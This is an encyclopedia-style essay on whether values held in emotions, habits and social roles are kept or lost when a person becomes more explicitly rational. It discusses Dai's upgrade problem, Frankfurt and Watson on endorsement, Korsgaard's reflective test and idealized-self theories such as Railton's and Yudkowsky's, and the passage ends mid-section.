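# Whether the values of the less rational parts of a mind survive when a person becomes more rational

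## The problem and what a faithful transfer would mean

People sometimes decide what to do by explicit reasoning, working from beliefs and aims they can state. Much of the time, they act on emotion, habit, a rule of thumb, or a sense of what someone in their role does. Advice on better thinking often recommends more explicit reasoning and less reliance on the rest. But some of people's values, the things they care about for their own sake, seem to show up only in their feelings and habits. Someone who stops acting on those feelings and habits may stop caring about some of what they valued, without ever having decided to.

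In January 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, put this question first in a list of open problems in human rationality. He asked how people, as they become more rational, transfer "our old values embodied in the less rational subsystems". He also asked which mental subsystem holds a person's real values, or how to weigh the subsystems against each other. A subsystem is "less rational" here if it guides choice without reasoning from stated beliefs and aims, whether or not it chooses well.

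### The upgrade problem

Dai's post *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019) calls this difficulty the Decision Theory Upgrade Problem. A decision theory is a procedure for making choices based on beliefs and aims. An agent faces the problem when it judges its current decision theory inadequate, wants a better one, and has to decide whether and how to carry its values over.

Dai suggests that a person may be running a mixture of decision procedures. One is reinforcement learning, the tendency to repeat what has brought reward. Another is a rough consequentialism, in which a person imagines the likely results of each action and picks the best. People also adopt social roles, such as "environmentalist" or "academic", and do what someone in that role would do, and they follow virtues and moral rules. Suppose a person replaces some of these with a procedure that seems more rational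 but needs a ranking of outcomes. The role of academic may have led them to spend hours on a student's bad draft, but it worked by matching a situation to a behaviour, so it contained no ranking that they could copy into the new procedure.

People who want to be "a bit more consequentialist" tend to skip this step. They assume that the consequentialist part of them already holds their real values, so nothing in the discarded parts needs to be carried over. Dai doubts that this is safe. Someone who moves from ordinary consequentialism to a theory as strange as updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation, clearly has to work out how to express their values in the new theory. To Dai, the move from role-based choice to consequentialism does not look very different, so it should raise the same worry. Commenters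 on the post disagreed about whether becoming consequentialist has to mean losing any values.

The post's companion problem gives a further reason for doubt. Dai observes that in some cases he cannot tell how good an outcome is, for instance when it affects an enormous number of people. Standard decision theory scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so if one outcome with a non-zero probability has an unknown value, the total is unknown too. A consequentialist part that cannot value some outcomes can hardly be a complete record of what someone cares about.

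The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI systems do what people want, summarized the post in January 2019. Dai replied that he had mostly been thinking about human rationality, but that a similar problem arises when an AI system has to learn values from a person who makes decisions differently than it does.

### Intuitive and explicit processes

Psychologists commonly divide the processes involved into two types, which Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call Type 1, roughly intuition, and Type 2, roughly reflection. Type 1 processing runs autonomously and does not require working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing does require working memory, and involves keeping an imagined situation separate from the actual one, so that a person can work out what would follow if things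 were different. Evans and Stanovich treat the many other contrasts in the literature, such as fast versus slow or unconscious versus conscious, as typical correlates that may be missing in a given case. On their account, intuition supplies a default response, which stands unless reflection intervenes.

They correct the popular picture in two ways that bear on values. First, the intuitive side is a set of systems, some inborn and others learned through practice, so a person who reasons more is not replacing one thing with another. Recovering a value from a habit may work differently from recovering one from an emotion. Second, they reject the belief that intuition is always responsible for biases and reflection for right answers, so the fact that a reaction is intuitive is not by itself a reason to discard it. Dai's mixture does not neatly match their division, since a person can think slowly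 and carefully about what a good academic would do.

Researchers still disagree about whether intuition and deliberation are two different kinds of processing. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports the suggestion that they differ only in degree, for example in how much they use working memory. Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested one version of that idea in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. Their 128 participants chose between two stocks 60 times, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and agreed with the statistically best answer 91%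 of the time, compared with 87%.

Forst and Glöckner compared several models against each person's choices, response times and confidence. Versions of a single model, in which pieces of evidence act on one another in parallel until they settle on an option, gave the best fit for 59% of participants. The mix of best-fitting models did not differ significantly between the two groups. They caution that other tasks may draw on different processes. A more basic limit for questions about values is that the instructions gave participants their aim. The experiment shows that deliberation helps people pursue a given aim, but not whether it changes what they aim at. Even if the difference is one of degree, a person who deliberates may still give weight to different considerations than before, and may stop considering others.

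### Three senses of "more rational"

A person can become more rational by becoming better informed, being more consistent, or reasoning more explicitly. For example, someone who keeps her promises out of loyalty becomes better informed if she learns that a friend has been lying to her. She becomes more consistent if she notices that she keeps promises to her friends but breaks them to her brother, and starts treating them the same way. She reasons more explicitly if she writes down a rule for when promises bind and follows it.

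The distinction between information and consistency is established in philosophy, although some philosophers argue that one reduces to the other. *Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) uses that term for coherence among a person's attitudes, and contrasts it with substantive rationality, which is responding properly to one's reasons, including the evidence. One of its examples is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that Ravi's beliefs clash while disagreeing about which one he should give up. Values can clash in the same way. The promise-keeper could become consistent by treating her brother better or her friends worse, and consistency alone does not settle which. She could therefore lose a value by becoming consistent, without learning anything that counted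 against it.

New information carries a different risk. It can reveal that a value refers to something that does not exist, which Dai calls an ontological crisis. A person can become more explicit without learning anything new or resolving any clash. The typical danger then is that she leaves something out of the rule, and if she really follows the rule, whatever she left out no longer affects what she does. Dai's upgrade problem arises most directly here, because his upgrader is replacing habits and roles with a procedure that uses only what someone has stated.

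### Four tests of faithfulness

A transfer is faithful if the person still cares about the same things afterward. There are at least four ways to check this, and they can give different results.

The easiest check is whether the new procedure gives the same verdicts as the old one in familiar cases. But a procedure that reproduces every old verdict also reproduces every old mistake, and those mistakes may be why the person wanted a change. Even if the two procedures agree in familiar cases, they may disagree in unfamiliar ones.

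Another check is whether the earlier self would approve of the change. One commenter on Dai's post raised a similar idea, asking why people who can use their current decision theory to see that it is inadequate can't also use it to find a replacement. Sometimes they may be able to. But people can often tell that something is wrong well before they can tell what would be right. If the mind is a mixture, it also matters which part judges the change. The consequentialist part will judge role-based choice inadequate by consequentialist standards, but this is only weak evidence that role-based choice held nothing of value. The earlier self may also reject a good change out of ignorance.

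The later self knows more, but its approval is an imperfect test because it judges with the values that remain after the change, and a person who has lost a value may not miss it. *Choosing for changing selves I* is an essay on decisions that alter the person making them, such as whether to become a parent. It argues that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves deserve some if they made sacrifices for which the person owes them gratitude. The essay leaves largely open how much weight each should get.

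People most want to know whether they still care about the same things for their own sake. A change can fail this test and leave behaviour almost untouched. *Value systematization*, a post on how simpler values come to absorb more numerous ones, gives an example from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to five basic concerns. According to the post, many Westerners have come to put the concern with harm first and to see the other four, which include loyalty, as ways of preventing it. Someone like this may stay loyal for years, and will give loyalty up only where it prevents no harm. This is also the hardest test to apply, because people may misreport their own ends and, according to the post, motives probably don't divide cleanly into ends and means.

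### A worked example

Another commenter on Dai's post proposed a procedure for deciding when to replace a current theory with a candidate. The agent lists some scenarios and weights each by its importance. For each scenario, it compares the two theories' recommendations and records a loss, which is larger the more wrong the candidate's recommendation is according to the current theory. The agent adopts the candidate if a gain in simplicity makes up for the weighted average loss. For a candidate *R*, this average is L(*R*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(*R*), where *w*ᵢ is the weight of scenario *i*, *d*ᵢ(*R*) is the loss in that scenario, and the weights add up to 1.

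Suppose the promise-keeper wants to replace her feeling of loyalty with one of two rules. Under the trust rule, she keeps a promise when the trust she would lose by breaking it outweighs the trouble of keeping it. Under the wishes rule, she keeps a promise when the person she made it to would still want her to if they knew all the facts. For comparison, she also scores the cruder rule of always keeping promises. She measures wrongness from 0 to 10 and weights each kind of case by how often it comes up. The numbers are invented for illustration.

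| Familiar case | Weight | What loyalty favours | Loss: always keep | Loss: trust rule | Loss: wishes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend move house, when a better invitation arrives | 0.4 | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaying a loan on the agreed day, when money is short | 0.3 | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarding her sister's secret from a cousin who would repeat it | 0.2 | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
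| Meeting a friend for lunch, when her child needs a hospital | 0.1 | Break | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The crude rule scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If she thinks a one-line rule is worth a full point, she will adopt it and sit through lunch while her child waits. Her weights are at fault, because they reflect how often a case arises but not how much is at stake in it. The other two rules have perfect scores, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

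Now a dying friend asks her, with nobody else in the room, to scatter his ashes at a distant lake. She promises, and he dies. Nobody else will ever know whether she goes. The trust rule allows her to stay at home, because no one's trust is at stake, but the wishes rule requires her to go. She could not have found this difference by collecting more ordinary cases, because in those the person who wants a promise kept is nearly always the person whose trust would suffer if she broke it.

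If she has a strong reaction to the new case, she can add it to the table. Suppose she gives it a weight of 0.2, scales the other weights down, and rates staying at home as an 8. The trust rule now scores 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is worse than always keeping promises, whose score falls to 0.72. The wishes rule stays at 0. But she may have no clear reaction, because she has never faced anything like it. Her old verdicts then offer no guidance, just as Dai's sense of value offered none about enormous numbers of people.

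The other tests do not settle which rule is more faithful either. Her earlier self would have approved of both rules if shown only the four familiar cases, but might have rejected the trust rule on hearing about the ashes. After ten years of following the trust rule, her later self may regard the trip to the lake as sentimental and be glad to have outgrown it. The test of caring for its own sake seems to favour the wishes rule, since the trust rule turns loyalty into a means of keeping a good name, but even this depends on what her loyalty was originally for.

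In an earlier post, *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai (2009) imagines an agent with an unconscious part that wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part that wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has instilled in it. The conscious part may love number theory for its own sake, though it acquired that love because mathematics was a route to status. Dai asks whose preferences someone should extract to make this agent more rational. If they extract those of the whole agent, status is the real value and number theory was only a means to it. If they extract those of the conscious part alone, number theory is kept, but only until the unconscious part changes the conscious part's ends again, so the result depends on when the preferences are extracted. One commenter saw no objection to this, pointing out that people love partners they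 met by chance. The remaining option is a compromise between the parts, but Dai admitted that he did not understand the rationale for it.

This toy model's goals are stipulated, so it is not evidence about what loyalty is for. But applying it to the promise-keeper reverses the result. If her loyalty was her mind's way of securing a good reputation, the trust rule is the faithful one, and the trip to the lake is an error that the old habit would have produced.

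### Five positions

Philosophers and psychologists have answered the question in five main ways. Some hold that a person's values are the ones they endorse on reflection, so the promise-keeper should ask which rule she endorses after thinking it over. A related view is that the right outcome is what an idealized version of her, with full information and better reasoning, would want. Others hold that intuitions contain values that reasoning cannot fully state, so any rule she writes down will probably leave out some of her loyalty. A more hopeful view is that people can use reasoning to learn values from habit, emotion and instinct, so she can treat her old reactions as information about what is worth wanting. The most sceptical deny that she has a settled set of values to carry over, because people form many of their preferences only when they face a choice or a question.

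## The view that a person's values are the ones they endorse on reflection

Some philosophers identify a person's values with what she endorses on reflection, meaning those of her desires and values that she approves of after thinking about them. On this view, a faithful transfer has to preserve only those. Suppose the promise-keeper thinks about the pull she feels toward the distant lake, where she promised to scatter her friend's ashes, and decides that she does not want to act on it. These philosophers would say that the pull was never fully one of her values, so she can drop it without losing anything.

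### Impulses that a person would not miss

The position looks strongest when people have impulses that horrify them. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother gives the drowning no value at all, not even a small value that better reasons outweigh. If the urge vanished, she would lose nothing she cared about. Anyone who treats every impulse as a value has to explain why hers deserves any weight.

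Watson thinks that a person can also see no value in acting on a lasting desire. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One sees some good in it but expects to find celibacy more fulfilling, so he gives something up. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them, and from his standpoint "no loss is sustained at all". Watson partly withdraws the example, since even this man might have to admit that sex would be pleasant. Another difficulty is that a reader who does not believe in the devil will probably think that the man is losing something, even if he disagrees. Everyone shares the mother's verdict on her urge, so her case cannot show whether the urge is worthless because she rejects it or because drowning a child is terrible.

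### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, avoids this problem by looking only at how a person's desires relate to one another. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, to understand them, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but no second-order volition to act on it.

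Frankfurt then imagines three addicts who have the same physical condition and take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt calls the third addict a "wanton" because he has no second-order volitions and does not care which of his desires he acts on.

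Suppose a doctor could cure both addicts. The cure would give the unwilling addict what he wanted but take from the willing addict something he wanted to keep. Their attitudes toward the craving can explain this difference, while its strength and cause cannot, because the craving is the same in both men. This example supports the endorsement view better than the mother's urge does, because it does not depend on anyone else's opinion of the drug.

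Frankfurt, however, allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and a whim about which desire to act on is poor evidence of what someone cares about for its own sake. He also separates reflection from reasoning. A wanton may deliberate skilfully about how to get what he wants, but he never asks which of his desires he wants to act on. Someone who replaced all his habits with a flawless decision procedure could still be a wanton, and he would then have no endorsements to help him check whether he had lost any of his values.

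### Valuing and merely wanting

Watson distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it by where the motive comes from. Hume held that reason works out how to satisfy desires but does not produce them. Plato held that reason also motivates, because to judge something good is already to want it, whereas hunger and anger arise whether or not a person judges their objects good. Watson accepts at least this much of Plato's view. He calls the considerations behind a person's all-things-considered judgements about what to do her valuational system, and whatever actually moves her to act her motivational system. The two must overlap considerably, since something that never inclined her to act would not be one of her values. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

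This account does not favour reason over feeling. People value eating and sex largely because they have appetites for them. Watson notes that people feel uneasy at the thought of living on tasteless capsules and never getting hungry, and that a eunuch may mourn the lost desire itself. A faithful transfer therefore has to keep the appetite, since a rule like "eat well" would not preserve what the person values. It also matters when the person reflects. Watson thinks that a being without these appetites could not fully understand their value, so someone who approves of losing one only after it is gone is badly placed to judge the loss.

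Watson treats habits that come from a person's upbringing the same way he treats appetites. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. They may feel guilty and think of divorce as "wicked", but Watson denies that this reaction is a value. On his account, when an academic spends hours on a student's bad draft because that is what academics do, her help expresses a value only if she believes on reflection that students deserve it. She can then state that value and keep it when she adopts a new procedure.

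Watson's answer doesn't resolve Dai's original worry that roles and habits hold values nobody has yet put into words, because it counts only what a person would articulate. Watson admits that for most people a coherent system of ends is "something of a fiction". Someone who keeps a promise to a dead man may be unable, even when calm, to explain why his wishes matter, but they may still matter to her. Sometimes the considered judgement itself is wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in a runaway slave but cannot bring himself to do it.

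### Hume's test

Watson traces a person's values to her own judgement of what is good, but neither he nor Frankfurt asks whether she would still endorse a motive after learning how she came to have it. Korsgaard (1992) does, in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she expanded into a book in 1996. Her subject is why moral demands bind anyone, but her method applies to other motives. She asks whether unreflective beliefs and motives can withstand reflection, including reflection on the true explanation of why people have them. Bernard Mandeville, for example, described virtue as something politicians invented to keep people in line. Korsgaard grants that this might reasonably explain how moral practices arose, but says nobody who believed it would stay committed to them.

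Korsgaard finds the test in David Hume, who held that moral judgements rest on feelings of approval and disapproval. If that is so, it makes no sense to ask whether the feelings are true, but people can still ask whether they have reason to be glad of them. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume answers from the standpoint of self-interest. Benevolent feelings are pleasant to have, they make others like us, and satisfying them is as rewarding as satisfying any other desire. Korsgaard stresses that Hume is claiming it is in a person's interest to be someone who does good for its own sake, not that each good deed benefits the person who does it.

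On Korsgaard's reading, Hume holds in the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that a mental faculty's verdicts have authority if people reach a positive verdict when they use the faculty to examine its own workings. The moral sense passes this test because it comes from sympathy, and people morally approve of sympathy. The understanding, which produces beliefs, fails because the more people reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confidence they have in its results.

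In Hume's version of the test, feelings are judged by other feelings, and reasoning on its own does worse than the moral sentiments. This should worry anyone who hopes to put explicit reasoning in charge. To apply the test, the promise-keeper would find out where her loyalty came from and notice how she then felt about it. She would probably feel confirmed in it if it grew out of affection for her friends, but she might be ashamed of it if it grew out of fear of gossip.

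The test may also be too easy to pass, since a moral sense that approved of malice might well approve of itself. Francis Hutcheson, from whom Korsgaard thinks Hume took the idea, answered a similar worry by saying that people can also judge the moral sense from the standpoint of self-interest or of benevolence toward others, but cannot ask whether something is good without taking some such standpoint. Hume's hardest case is the "sensible knave", who cheats only when it will do no real damage to the system of justice. The promise about the ashes is similar, because nobody would find out if it were broken. Hume's answer, as Korsgaard reconstructs it, is that other people's opinions affect the knave so deeply that he will despise himself for what they would think if they knew. She makes an exception for a knave who is "very hardened indeed". So the result of the test depends on which feelings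 a person still has, and ten years of following the trust rule might harden the promise-keeper too.

Korsgaard's own theory is more fine-grained than Hume's. According to *クリスティン・コースガード「反省の権威」*, a Japanese summary of her third lecture, a particular motive or impulse counts as a reason only if it passes the test of reflection itself; approving of the general disposition is not enough. This distinction is useful for asking which values survive when a person becomes more rational, because the person may endorse loyalty in general but reject some of its promptings, such as an urge to lie in court for a friend.

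### Siding with the conscious mind

A blunter version appeared on the forum LessWrong in Scott Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), a response to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argues that when people talk about self-control problems, they are often just saying what others want to hear. A man who loses his family through drinking gets some pity if he calls himself a fool, but none if he says he likes whiskey better than his wife and children. Alexander calls this view the Cynic's Theory. On the Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop drinking, and an unconscious force takes over his actions.

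Alexander argues that the two theories differ only over which preference to call real. In both, the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and sincerely believes, and the unconscious mind determines what he does. As evidence that such beliefs are sincere, Alexander says he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. If he is right about the theories, observing the drinker's behaviour cannot show which is correct, and choosing between them is a value judgement. Alexander sides with conscious minds because they are potentially rational, informed by morality and capable of experience. He thinks unconscious minds are none of these things, so their preferences don't matter.

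A comment under the post illustrates what he gets right. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder described rituals such as touching a red dish every time they went out the back door, sometimes from a nagging doubt that their mother would die otherwise, even though they knew the dish could make no difference. If they lost this compulsion, they would lose nothing else, and they would still love their mother. But the ritual drew on a concern that they fully endorse. People who reject an impulse should therefore check whether it was serving something they want to keep, and whether anything else in them would continue to serve it.

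A year later Alexander made his own position harder to defend. In a comment on his post *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), he predicted that conscious reflections would correlate only loosely with people's decisions, and would more often be justifications produced afterward. The endorsement view can survive this, since the unwilling addict's wish to refrain always loses to the craving and still seems to be his own. But Alexander also thinks conscious beliefs tend to be the ones that make a good impression, so a person who reflects to find her values may instead find the values that look good to have.

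### Dai's two-part agent

Dai's toy model in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* makes this problem as severe as possible. The unconscious part of the mind, the "master", seeks things like status but cannot act. It controls the conscious part, the "slave", through pain and pleasure and by rewriting its aims, and the slave notices only that its interests change. For example, a number theorist one day has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy. An agent like this can honestly say that it seeks power for altruistic reasons, then lose its altruism once the power is secure.

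The agent's real values might be whatever the agent as a whole pursues, which would make number theory only a means to status. In support, Dai notes that any mind contains subroutines with their own subgoals, which nobody counts among the mind's real preferences. This reading predicts the agent's behaviour well, but it implies that the mathematician, the only part of the agent that consciously loves anything, is wrong about what she loves. Dai adds that the slave differs from an ordinary subroutine because it might overthrow the master, for example by launching an altruistic AI before the master could delete the slave's altruism.

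Someone who accepts the endorsement view would count only the slave's values as the person's own, even though Dai worries that the slave's preferences are unstable. One commenter compared those preferences to love for a partner met by chance. This rightly suggests that a value can be a person's own even if it arose by chance, but the slave's preferences also change when it suits the master.

The master can also shape the attitudes that do the endorsing. The slave in Dai's model wants pleasure but does not want its brain wired for constant pleasure, and it does not quite know why. The master gave it this aversion because a wired-up slave would have little chance of sex, status or power. The aversion concerns how the slave's own desire for pleasure should be satisfied, so it is much like the attitudes on which Frankfurt relies. If the master can install it, the master may also have produced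 the slave's approval of its other aims. Watson raised the same problem in *Free Will* (1982). He asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he conceded that indoctrination was a problem for his own account as well.

Korsgaard's method suggests telling the slave about the master and seeing what it still endorses. When a commenter asked what would happen, Dai answered that he didn't know. The mathematician might go on loving number theory, or she might react like someone who has just come to believe Mandeville. Either reaction would be informative if the master did not interfere with it. If he would interfere, one could ask what she would endorse if she knew everything and nobody interfered, but that question is about hypothetical endorsement, and she can no longer answer it just by reflecting.

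The remaining candidate is a compromise between the two parts, which Dai associates with the economist Robin Hanson. A compromise needs a way to weigh the master's desire for status against the slave's interest in number theory, and neither part's preferences supply one. It also assumes that the master's wants deserve some weight just because they exist, and by that principle, so does the mother's urge to drown her child. One commenter proposed that the slave should weigh the master's preferences exactly as much as it cares about the master. That would work, but it amounts to using the slave's values alone.

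Dai assumes this division in his model, but people's minds may not be divided this way. One of Alexander's commenters had acted against their own better judgement and thought this showed only that a single mind can be in conflict. If the unconscious mind has no goals of its own, there is little reason for a compromise. What a person endorses would still be unstable, because a new job or new friends can also change it.

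### What gives the endorsing attitude its authority

Even if nobody has tampered with a person's second-order volitions, they are still desires, and Watson asks why they should count for more than the desires they are about. Adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire, and the person may not care which of her second-order volitions wins. If a third-order volition has to endorse the second-order one, the same question arises about the third, and so on without end.

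Frankfurt admits that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but he argues that a person can end it without being arbitrary. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has made a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. If anyone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly say that the question does not arise. Watson objects that this is still arbitrary, because the decisive commitment is only a refusal to go further. Frankfurt seems to have described how people stop asking, but not what makes it right to stop there, since the willing addict is as decisive as anyone.

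Watson argues instead that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that their attitudes to their own desires follow from the answer. He adds that a person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, so she cannot coherently disown them all at once. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values, because he gives no reasons for holding those values or for ranking them above desire. Watson also leaves open which source of motivation a given person identifies with. He can fairly answer that everyone has to judge from some standpoint, but this gives the promise-keeper no reason to judge from her stated principles rather than from her loyalty.

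Korsgaard thinks a satisfactory answer must make it impossible, unnecessary or incoherent to ask "why?" again. She criticizes moral realists for simply declaring that some things are obligatory in themselves, and Frankfurt's decisive commitment seems open to the same complaint. She also raises the problem for herself in a passage of the 1996 book quoted in Philosophy News' *“Reason” means reflective success*. She says that to treat a desire as a reason, one must decide that one endorses it on reflection, and then asks, "For how do I decide that?"

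According to Plauché's *Summary* (2002), Korsgaard's theory ends with practical identity and the value of one's own humanity. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself, such as friend or parent. The promise-keeper has a reason to go to the lake if staying at home would mean no longer being the friend she takes herself to be. She could give up that identity, but because she is a reflective human being, she needs some identity to have reasons at all. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must also value her own humanity.

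If this argument works, the regress ends in a value that all reflective people share, which is better than ending in a decision to stop. But the promise-keeper wants to know whether being this particular friend is part of what she values or a role she can give up. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on the lectures, asks why the reflective self has to endorse or reject anything instead of just watching, why it must try to do so for general reasons, and how it determines those reasons. The last of these is the promise-keeper's question. She has better grounds for trusting her rejection of the trip if she has learned something that discredits the pull, for instance that it is only an old fear of gossip. Otherwise, she has two conflicting attitudes, and the fact that one is about the other does not show that it is the one to keep.

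## The view that the right outcome is what an idealized self would want

People reflect on their values with whatever information and patience they have. The promise-keeper might reject the trip to the lake because she is tired or has misremembered what her friend asked for. Some philosophers therefore replace her actual approval with that of her idealized self, who is fully informed and reasons better. Rosati (1995) finds the idea in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and names John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who developed it.

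On this view, a transfer is faithful if the person ends up with the values that her idealized self would want her to have. This gives her a standard to appeal to when her present attitudes conflict, and it allows that her current views may be wrong even after careful reflection.

### Why actual desires are not enough

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual choice his "decision" and the choice he would make if he knew better his "volition".

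Railton makes a similar point about a person's good in his essay *Moral Realism* (1986), reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, since facts about the person, the object and the setting explain both reactions. But people often find out later that their wants reflected ignorance or confusion, so Railton thinks that merely wanting something is too weak a basis for calling it good for the person.

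Fred's case is easy because he wanted a diamond all along, and information only changes how he tries to get one. Cases where better information or reasoning would change a person's ends are harder. Brandt, Railton, Michael Smith and Yudkowsky each describe a procedure for handling them, but they disagree about which changes count as improvements.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposes a procedure for testing desires, which Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. It applies to things a person wants for their own sake, which Brandt identifies by asking whether she would still want them if she put their likely consequences out of her mind. She then repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt calls this "cognitive psychotherapy", but it excludes much of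 what real therapists do. He wants only facts and logic to affect the result, so nobody may sway her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques.

Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational if it would die out. He then proposes that philosophers can talk about what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

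Brandt acknowledges the surprising consequence that desires count as rational if people learned them so firmly at an early age that no exposure to facts would remove them. Sennett objects that an alcoholic may still crave drink after losing his family and his job, even though he fully understands that drinking caused these losses. Sennett suggests a third category, for desires that the treatment neither weakens nor strengthens. This seems right, and it matters for values that come from habit, which may resist facts only because the person learned them so deeply.

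### Railton's informed adviser

In Railton's version, the idealized self acts as an adviser to the actual person. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's actual situation.

Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, but clear liquids would help. The idealized Lonnie knows this, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

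A+ gives advice rather than reporting what he wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed the procedure this way to avoid the conditional fallacy. Roughly, this is the mistake of judging what is good for a person by imagining a change that removes the circumstances that made it good. For example, a traveller who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but an ignorant traveller should probably buy one.

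Smith draws the same distinction in *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), where he argues that people have reason to follow their idealized selves' advice, not their example. For example, the idealized self of Watson's squash player would feel no rage and could walk over to shake the winner's hand, but would probably advise the actual player to leave the court before he hits someone.

Murphy (1999) points out that, unlike Sidgwick and Brandt, Railton relies on second-order desires. The idealized self, A+, has attitudes toward the desires of the actual self, A, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict has attitudes toward his craving. The main difference is that A+ knows things the addict may not, such as what life without the drug would be like.

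### Smith's coherent desires and reflective equilibrium

According to *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008), Smith thinks a person is fully rational if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith thinks information alone is not enough, because someone could know everything relevant and still have a jumble of unconnected desires. He therefore takes correct deliberation to include making one's desires more coherent and unified. The person looks for general desires that would explain her particular ones, and tends to drop any that do not fit.

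The method behind this demand is reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle clashes with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until the two agree. In a wider version, she also considers background theories, such as how people acquire their morals. The promise-keeper did something like this when she added the dying friend to her table and saw the trust rule's score get worse.

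Smith extends the method from judgements to desires. If an argument convinces someone that an outcome is worth wanting for its own sake, coherence requires her to want it. He also holds that a desire can justify an action only if everyone's idealized self would share it, because otherwise the desire would be too arbitrary. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough, because it might be an accident. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, there could have been people who wanted only something else.

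Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we can expect ideal reasoners to converge in what they want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that this part of the book failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each reach reflective equilibrium. One becomes a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total welfare, and the other a contractualist, who wants principles that people could justify to one another. Each has considered the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. At most one of them can be reasoning ideally, but to say which, Smith would need to know whose premises were credible. He cannot define credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using convergence to establish that there is such a truth.

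Reflective equilibrium has a "garbage-in, garbage-out" problem. It can make a person's values agree with one another, but the result is only as good as the values she started with. Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners by ruling out group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he could not define either one without assuming which desires were correct. He still uses idealization, but he now tries to derive what is desirable from the nature of agency, rather than relying on coherence to make different people's values converge.

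### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would model how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and act where those wishes agreed. He treated this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

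Fred's diamond illustrates the effect of knowing more. Thinking faster matters when a person would find a better plan if he had another week. Wanting to be a better person can change the outcome more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, as he hopes to, he would be horrified by his earlier decision. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

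He uses three terms for ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

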